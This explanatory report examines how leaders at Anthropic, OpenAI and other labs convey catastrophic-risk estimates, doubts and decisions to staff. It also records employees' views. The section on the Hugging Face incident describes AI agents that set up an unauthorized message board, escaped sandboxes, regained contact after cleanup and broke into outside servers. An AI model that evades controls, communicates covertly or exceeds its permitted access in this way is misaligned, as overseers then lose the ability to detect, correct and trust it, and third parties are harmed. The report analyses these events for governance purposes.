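# How AI company leaders communicate uncertain risk judgments to their own employees

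## What is a risk judgment, and who inside an AI company hears it?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders believe the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, yet they ask their staff to help build it. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Nobody can measure this danger well, because there are no past cases to count and the tests that companies run on their models bear on it only indirectly. Leaders still have to judge the risk when they decide whether to go ahead with each training run or release. They then have to decide how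 much of that judgment, including their doubts, to share with employees.

AI companies publish safety frameworks that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The people who apply the frameworks' capability thresholds and tests rely a good deal on personal judgment. The science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

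### Five parts of a risk judgment

A risk judgment is a view about how likely and how severe a harm is, with the confidence behind it and the action its holder thinks it justifies. A leader who wanted to pass one on whole would have to tell staff five things:

1. The estimate or range: how likely the harm is, over what period, and what counts as the harm.
2. The reasons for doubt: what the leader does not know, and where informed colleagues disagree.
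3. The evidence that would change it: a test result, incident or research finding that would push the estimate up or down.
4. The decision it supports, such as training a model, releasing it, delaying it or spending more on safeguards.
5. What employees may do if they disagree: whom they can tell, whether an objection can still alter the decision, and what protects the person who makes it.

The estimate needs to specify the outcome as well as its probability, because companies define "catastrophic" differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats. An executive who reports a 5% chance of catastrophe could therefore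 mean a 5% chance of an incident that kills 51 people or a 5% chance of extinction.

Leaders can usually name the sources of their doubt. OpenAI treats a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because new ways of prompting and equipping the model can draw out abilities that testers missed. It has also treated some models as past a danger threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out. The company commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Employees who knew those conditions would know what to watch for.

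The decision has to be kept separate from the estimate because the estimate does not settle it. Anthropic reserves the option to go ahead partly by arguing that a model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the danger rival systems already pose, even when it judges the industry's total risk to be high. An employee could accept every number in such an argument and still reject the conclusion, because whether to run a large risk because others will run it anyway is partly a moral question.

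The fullest published standard on disagreement is the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who clearly communicate the company's framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. None of the examples involves leaders telling staff what they think the odds are or how unsure they feel.

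### Two leaders who both say 10%

Suppose a chief executive has two pictures of the next few years. In the first, today's safety methods keep working as models improve, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%. In the second, the methods break down once models can outwit their testers, and the chance is 37%. The executive finds the first picture more believable and gives it 75% of the weight, which leaves 25% for the second. The overall chance is the weighted average:

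0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 37% = 0.75% + 9.25% = 10%

A second executive, at another company, also says 10%, but has a single picture of what will happen, in which the safety methods mostly work. About one time in ten in this picture, bad luck, such as the theft of a model at the wrong moment, leads to disaster anyway.

The two executives would sound identical at a company meeting. But the first expects the right figure for the actual world to be near either 1% or 37%, rather than 10%, and it is urgent to find out which.

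Now let researchers devise an experiment that the safety methods would fail with 80% probability if the pessimistic picture is right and with 20% probability if the optimistic one is. Bayes' rule, which reweights each picture by how well it predicted the result, gives the pessimistic picture a new weight after a failure:

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 57%

The first executive's overall estimate then rises from 10% to about 22%, whereas a pass would cut it to about 4%. The second executive's estimate may not change, since the experiment has no bearing on luck. So the first has a reason to delay a large training run until the result is known, while the second would do better to spend those months on security.

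Staff who hear only "10%" cannot tell which of the two leaders they work for. A researcher who gives the pessimistic picture 60% of the weight, and so estimates the total risk at about 23%, knows that the boss is more optimistic but not where they disagree. A colleague whose own estimate is 10% may assume an agreement that does not exist. A range such as "somewhere between 1% and 37%" would not help much, because it sounds like vagueness about one quantity and leaves out the weights and the two explanations.

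The weights are guesses too, and nobody measured the 75% any better than the 10%. An executive could still convey the useful content without precise percentages, by telling staff that things will probably be fine, but that there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that current methods stop working, in which case the company is in serious trouble.

A bare figure also means different things to different audiences. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while in ordinary life almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane or a drug. Labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, who may hear the number much as the public does.

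### Who knows what

The formal path of a risk judgment is easiest to trace at Anthropic. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal comments, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, receive the draft and comments and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also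 approve the report.

How much other employees see depends on their clearance. At least 200 people receive the final report unredacted, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. This is a mild form of compartmentalization, the practice of limiting information to the employees who need it for their work.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to the company's 2025 update to its rules. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI says executives brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets at least some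 of its information from the people whose decisions it oversees. Some members can assess the technical evidence themselves. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, and the OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. These arrangements may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

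According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a separate AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Companies that sign the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* can help show clear lines of responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

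We can guess from rules like these who tends to know which part of a risk judgment. Safety reviewers probably know the reasons for doubt best, because they have seen tests give ambiguous results. Executives know the decision and the commercial pressure around it. Directors mostly see a case that executives have already approved. A researcher may notice a worrying result before any reviewer does but never learn how much it affected the decision. Staff in sales, finance or recruiting depend on what leaders tell the whole company and on news coverage.

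### Channels, and what employees do with a concern

| Channel | Who hears it | How outsiders usually learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide meeting | All staff, who may be able to question leaders | Accounts from people who attended, or leaked recordings |
| Executive's memo | All staff or one division | Leaks, and now and then the company's own publication |
| Internal chat | Whoever is in the channel | Leaked messages or court filings |
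| Risk report | Cleared specialists in full, others with redactions | The company's public version |
| Line management | A manager, then perhaps an executive | Seldom, unless somebody leaves or sues |
| Confidential report of a breach | Named recipients, sometimes the board | Hardly ever |

Leaders mostly use the first three channels to share their views with staff, and staff use the last two to raise concerns. Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the safety policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI counts employee escalation as one of the ways it detects safety incidents.

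Channels like these suit an employee who has seen a rule broken or a system misbehave, but they suit the researcher with the 60% weight much less, because a leader can be too optimistic without breaking any rule. At Anthropic, the comment stage of a draft Risk Report is a better place to argue that a leader is too optimistic, since the board receives the comments with the report, but this only helps people the drafters consult.

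Four terms describe what employees do with a concern. Voice means voluntarily raising a concern, objection or suggestion with someone who could act on it. Silence means withholding a relevant concern. Exit means leaving the organisation, whether or not the reasons become public. In whistleblowing, a current or former employee discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. The categories overlap, because someone who resigns and then warns a regulator has done at least two of these.

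### What outsiders can and cannot see

Hardly any of this communication is public, and the leaks and resignations that reveal some of it over-represent conflict. An employee who found a meeting reassuring has little reason to send a reporter the recording. One Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, Axios reported, but colleagues who weighed the same facts and stayed mostly leave no public record. So although a leaked memo is good evidence that a leader wrote those words, it is poor evidence that they were typical.

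The accounts of who reviews and approves what at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from the companies themselves, whose statements tend to emphasize agreement. The existence of a published reporting channel doesn't show how much employees use it. The research group GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports and public safety goals for their transparency, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

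The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web added the denial and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, while the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, but the two sides disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding a team. Neither account shows whether a reviewer with an alarming result can now reach the company's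 leaders more easily or less easily than before.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, started inside the company in November 2026. The assessors have an on-site workspace and a protocol for discussions with employees, but they are studying the alignment of the models, the safeguards and the monitoring systems, and cover how executives talk to staff only incidentally. No outsider sees everyday communication, such as a manager's answer to a nervous new hire, or the doubts an executive cuts from a memo before sending it.

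## What have leaders told their staff about catastrophic risk?

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed catastrophic risk with their staff in memos, chat posts and company meetings, and reporters and court records have made parts of a few of these messages public. The oldest and most explicit of these is a memo Dario Amodei wrote in 2022, a year after co-founding Anthropic. It put a 20 to 30% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work, leading to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". Amodei added that truly capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". The Washington Post published these lines from court records in November 2026, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts the article at length.

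### Amodei's memos and talks at Anthropic

When an interviewer asked in 2025 for Amodei's "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Amodei said 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That falls in the middle of the memo's range, so Amodei seems to have given employees and the public similar numbers. The figure also barely changed over three years in which AI improved enormously. Perhaps the good and bad news about the technology cancelled out. But the number may also reflect Amodei's general outlook more than an estimate updated on new evidence, in which case employees could learn little from tracking it.

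Amodei now addresses the whole company twice a month, in talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and posts long memos on the company's Slack. The Post's reporters interviewed over a dozen people who knew the company's culture, including some current or former employees. They said Amodei often describes a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. According to the Post, staff treat several beliefs from his essays and talks as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development.

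Employees who believe that some company will inevitably run a 25% chance of disaster have little reason to ask whether the risk is worth taking. They are left to ask whether Anthropic would be more careful than its rivals. One former employee told the Post that the prevailing attitude was roughly that because Anthropic acts responsibly, acquiring more power is the responsible thing for it to do.

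This is secondhand evidence from people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The published extracts don't include a whole talk, so Amodei may well spend half of each one on doubts. The audience is also unusual. Former employees told the Post that Anthropic screened recruits, even for back-office jobs, with a "culture interview", so many listeners probably shared some of Amodei's premises before the first talk.

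Staff also use Slack to warn leaders. In mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team wrote to Amodei that the model could help somebody create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile. Their message gave Amodei more to act on than a percentage would have, because it tied a particular harm to a particular model and came before the release.

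Employees also read what Amodei tells the public, and that message changed quickly in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. About a month later, Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay covered by CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. In it, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six to 12 months, according to the Associated Press report in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026).

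The two positions are compatible, since a chief executive can think that the company's safeguards are adequate for its present models and also that the industry is moving too fast for future ones. Still, an employee who had defended the first position to friends in August would want to know what had changed by September. The warning, as reported, also does not indicate how likely Amodei thinks such a takeover is.

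In a November speech, before Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised that the company would "pace" training and deployment, meaning it would control their speed so that safety work could keep up. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. This is a strong promise about when to train and deploy, but it depends on the company's own confidence, and Amodei did not name a test result that would show that confidence to be misplaced.

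### What OpenAI's leaders did not know in July

OpenAI's leaders faced a more concrete problem in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* dates the break-in to August, but the companies' disclosures date it to July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

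According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server for software packages on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not given these agents any way to communicate, but they began to use the server as a message board, and on May 26 one of them used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May.

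On July 5, security staff opened an incident after heavy agent traffic had crashed the server. They closed a known loophole, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. The hacking tests resumed. The leaders responsible for the response did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

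People at OpenAI had seen the best early evidence at least five weeks before the leaders handling the July outage needed it. OpenAI did not explain in the post whether the team reported what it had seen, reported it to the wrong people or took it for an ordinary bug. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. But during the first days of July, these leaders could not have given their staff an accurate judgment of this risk, however candid they wanted to be, because they didn't have the facts.

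The company's public description of the danger changed as it investigated. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. By August 26, it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

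Staff found reasons for the change during the investigation. Unauthorized communication between agents had become more common over the course of one training run, so the training process had probably encouraged it. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents had kept trying increasingly risky methods on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring, which automatically checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had been running such monitors on many of its training runs but not on these tests.

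Staff who read the August post got a fuller account of OpenAI's reasoning than most employees get of a risk decision, but they got it at the same time as everyone else. OpenAI did not describe in either post what executives had told staff in the five weeks between the two.

### The training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It announced both measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), adding that its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training and tests continued.

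OpenAI gave two main reasons for the pause: the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason to a TIME reporter. According to the newsletter The Deep View, he said that no single incident had caused the decision and that the company's most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers want. The reason for a pause affects what should end it. Stronger sandboxes would deal with most of the problem if it was a single escape, but if several models were misaligned, the company would need evidence that the models themselves had improved.

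OpenAI said that it wanted both kinds of evidence before it restarted the largest run. On August 28, ten days after the announcement, it restarted a large run that it had held back, and it disclosed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The post also reported some encouraging results on test problems modelled on the July incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never tried. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so these results support the decision to restart only indirectly.

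Employees experienced the pause mainly through changes to their work. OpenAI moved people onto security, safety and alignment projects, and a significant number of research jobs stayed off until they were moved to more secure systems, starting with safety work. The company estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of whatever it was monitoring. A researcher whose experiments had stopped could infer that leaders now took the danger seriously enough to halt work and spend computing power on monitoring, and perhaps trusted that more than a memo. But the researcher couldn't infer how likely leaders thought the danger was, or what result would have kept the largest run on hold into the autumn.

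### Mark Chen's memo and the safety reorganisation

In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. According to WIRED, which saw the memo, Chen wrote that the demands on safety kept rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", and release cycles had become much shorter as a result.

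Chen argued that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A safety specialist who joins a project at the start can change how researchers train a model, rather than only asking for fixes or a delay once the product is finished. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a launch than one that reports separately. OpenAI had now put safety under a research leader for the second time in under two years, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the time of the change.

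In the lines reporters quoted, Chen treated the faster cadence as a given that safety had to adapt to. Employees could reasonably have concluded that speed was settled and that only the company's structure could change. On August 18 they read that OpenAI had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The incident and the findings about Astra may fully explain the slowdown, but anyone who had relied on the memo to predict how leaders would respond to risk would have been wrong.

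OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the same month. According to The Next Web, Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The Next Web argued that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. It also gave the best counterargument, that warnings can pile up unread in a central team, far from the engineers who could act on them.

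The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each view. The Preparedness team existed in late May, when colleagues noticed the message board, but their observation still did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. On the other hand, the observation was lost somewhere between teams, and adding more separate owners of risk could make that more likely. Under either structure, people who see a strange result need to know whom to tell.

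Frequent reorganisation makes this harder to know. The Financial Times reported that the reshuffles had frustrated staff. Meanwhile, Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web. Nothing in the report suggests that he meant safety work, but an employee who heard about both changes might have wondered whether he did.

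### Altman's September meeting

In the week of September 7, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development of advanced AI, possibly in coordination with other labs. He acknowledged that some companies might not agree to slow down. Bloomberg reported the meeting, and Free Press Journal relayed its account in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

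OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning against racing ahead. On September 8, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Bloomberg described growing anxiety inside the labs.

CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman had already backed pacing publicly in late July, when workers at leading labs called for it in the Pacing the Frontier letter. In August he wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September staff heard a more tentative version, less than two weeks after OpenAI restarted its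 large training run.

The doubt Altman shared with employees was about other companies, and only indirectly about the technology. It was still useful to hear, because a company that slows down alone bears the full commercial loss and may reduce the overall danger only a little. There was also a legal doubt, since OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, would allow an industry-wide slowdown. The published account does not include what Altman would do if the other companies refused, which is probably the most important part of the plan for an employee deciding whether to stay.

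Long-serving staff had also heard Altman's assessment of the danger change before. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, compiled company leaders' public statements up to late 2025. In 2023 Altman talked about "lights out for all of us", but in a 2025 essay he suggested that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". Kumar reported in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'* that by September 2026 Altman was publicly calling for slower development, independent audits and shared safety standards. Each change may have had good reasons, but employees could test those reasons only if Altman had said beforehand what evidence he would find alarming or reassuring.

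### How much of a risk judgment did these messages contain?

Three of the internal messages have survived in enough detail to compare with the five parts of a complete risk judgment.

| Part | Amodei's memo, 2022 | Chen's memo, July 2026 | Altman's meeting, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 20–30% chance that AGI destroys or permanently stunts humanity, with no period quoted | None quoted | None reported |
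| Reasons for doubt | None quoted | None quoted | Rivals may refuse to slow down |
| Evidence that would change it | None quoted | None quoted | None reported |
| Decision | None quoted | Put the safety teams under a research executive | Perhaps slow development, possibly with other labs |
| What employees may do if they disagree | None quoted | None quoted | None reported |

The gaps in the table show only what is missing from the public record. Reporters and lawyers quote the most striking lines of a document, so they seldom quote a sentence telling staff where to send objections. The September meeting may have included an hour of questions. Even so, no extract includes both a number for the risk and a decision. Amodei's gives a number, while Chen's and Altman's describe decisions. The OpenAI messages don't show whether the leaders who were reorganising safety and considering a slowdown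 thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 30%.

Some senior staff gave fuller judgments in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Readers of the post learned the outcome, the period, a lower bound on the probability and the main reason for worry. Hubinger wrote it to support the researcher who had just resigned, so colleagues also saw a senior employee publicly agree with a harsh critic of the company.

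Pachocki gave no probability but was clearer than Altman about the reasons for slowing down. In the essay, "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This suggests that better alignment and monitoring would change Pachocki's mind, though Pachocki didn't define "sufficient".

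Posts on X remain available in full, while a company meeting may be reported in only two sentences of a news story. The available record is therefore weak evidence that leaders are more open with the public than with their own employees. For outsiders and for employees who missed the meeting, the best available guide to a leader's views is often something the leader published.

None of the surviving extracts from the three messages covers the last row of the table. In October, after dismissing three safety researchers, OpenAI responded to their open letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company had communicated their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

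### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's compilation also covers leaders at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It records what they said in interviews, speeches and testimony. Their employees could read these statements, but the compilation is not evidence of what the leaders say in internal meetings.

Google DeepMind's staff could hear different tones on AI risk from two leaders. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said that the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change, and has compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do good but could also be "terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said around the time of an international AI summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The two may agree about the facts, but a Google DeepMind researcher who wonders how much delay the company would accept for safety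 has to guess whose emphasis will prevail when it decides on a launch.

Meta's leaders were mostly dismissive in public. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, took the danger of bioweapons seriously but was more concerned about an untrustworthy government or company controlling very strong AI, and he treated deception by AI systems as a theoretical, longer-term problem. Their position was also a risk judgment, and quite a confident one, but it was clear to employees who disagreed with it.

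Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". The institute found no discussion of extreme risks in xAI's corporate communications. Musk's range overlaps with the estimates from Amodei and Hubinger, but "goes bad" could cover anything from a lasting economic disaster to extinction, so the overlap is weak evidence that the three agree.

### What employees learn from formal documents

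Leaders decide what to say in memos and speeches, but some formal rules require companies to share risk assessments with staff. Anthropic's rules provide for more sharing than OpenAI's, since everyone with regular clearance gets at least a lightly redacted copy of each Risk Report. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI employees therefore have to know there is something to request, and they get a summary instead of the full argument.

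The board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions originally included Altman and several senior technical staff. By the time of the 2025 update, Altman was no longer on it, and of the technical staff only Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight, were still in the same or similar jobs, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Altman's departure from the committee made it more independent of the executives it oversees. But with so many of the others gone from their roles, a new employee who wonders why the company once judged a model safe may find few of the original members to ask.

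OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much a formal judgment can convey. Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be capable of this, then ran more tests. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but its training data might have contained the answers, so staff built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold.

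Anyone at the company could follow how the evidence turned a suspicion into a conclusion, but the release decision is harder to follow. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers can tell from this that leaders approved the release, but not how close the decision was or whether any reviewer opposed it.

With firm rules, employees can also know in advance what leaders will do. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be right, but staff can no longer point to a type of finding that would stop training. More now depends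 on what leaders make of a finding and what they think competitors are doing.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer instructions on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. Its monitoring system now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

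With rules like these, the team that noticed the message board in May would have had a much better idea of what to do.

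## What do staff believe about the risk, and how do leaders find out?

Most of what outsiders know about employees' beliefs comes from people who volunteered them. A few researchers have posted their views under their own names, others have talked anonymously to reporters, and in the summer of 2026 more than 1,300 people signed an open letter. Companies have also asked their staff questions, but the published examples are mostly about what a model can do.

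### Three researchers on X

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios published the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, along with replies from two colleagues who were staying.

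Coxon did not name these people, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly. It fits Dario Amodei rather badly, at least on probability, because the 2022 memo and the 2025 interview gave nearly the same figure. But a leader can give both audiences the same figure and still sound much more frightened to one of them.

In one of the replies, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The worry was about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more powerful successors.

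How somebody like Hubinger answers a company depends heavily on the question. A manager who asked whether the next release was dangerous might hear that it was fine and learn nothing about the 10%.

The other reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks thinks they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they expect less responsible rivals to build it first if they stop. Marks wrote that current methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it, and that the plan, insofar as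 there is one, is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

Marks gave no figures for the link between seniority and concern, and presumably got the impression from conversations at work. The link has at least two possible explanations. Senior staff may have seen unreleased models and alarming test results that juniors have not. If so, leaders have evidence they could share with everyone else. Or the people who rose to the top of a company like Anthropic may have been worried about AI before they arrived, which would give junior employees much less reason to defer to them.

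Critics say the companies are simply hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Axios reported this criticism but said its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly spooked. Hubinger's public statement that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence is also evidence against the hype theory, because it seems unlikely to attract investors, though it might invite regulation.

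### The complaint in November

By late November, the mood among some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had turned against their executives. Mills (2026) talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

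Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees of frontier developers felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills does not say how many held this view or which executives they meant, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. These measures are relevant, but an executive could approve all of them without understanding what the researchers were worried about.

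### How these accounts could all be true

Marks said in September that the most senior people were the most concerned, but in November employees said the people at the top did not grasp the danger. They may have meant different people. Marks works in research and probably had research leads in mind, whereas the employees were complaining about executives, whose days are full of customers, investors and regulators.

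An executive can also be very worried about the next decade, and even put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, without knowing about recent events at the company. That gap matters to the person running the tests. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage, for example, did not know about the agents' message board, which colleagues had noticed in May.

Coxon's claim might help explain the November complaint. If leaders confess their fears to close colleagues and sound measured everywhere else, an engineer who knows them only from interviews and company meetings will think they are complacent. Their actions may not correct that impression, because a frightened leader who expects rivals to keep going anyway may release the same model on the same day as a relaxed leader would.

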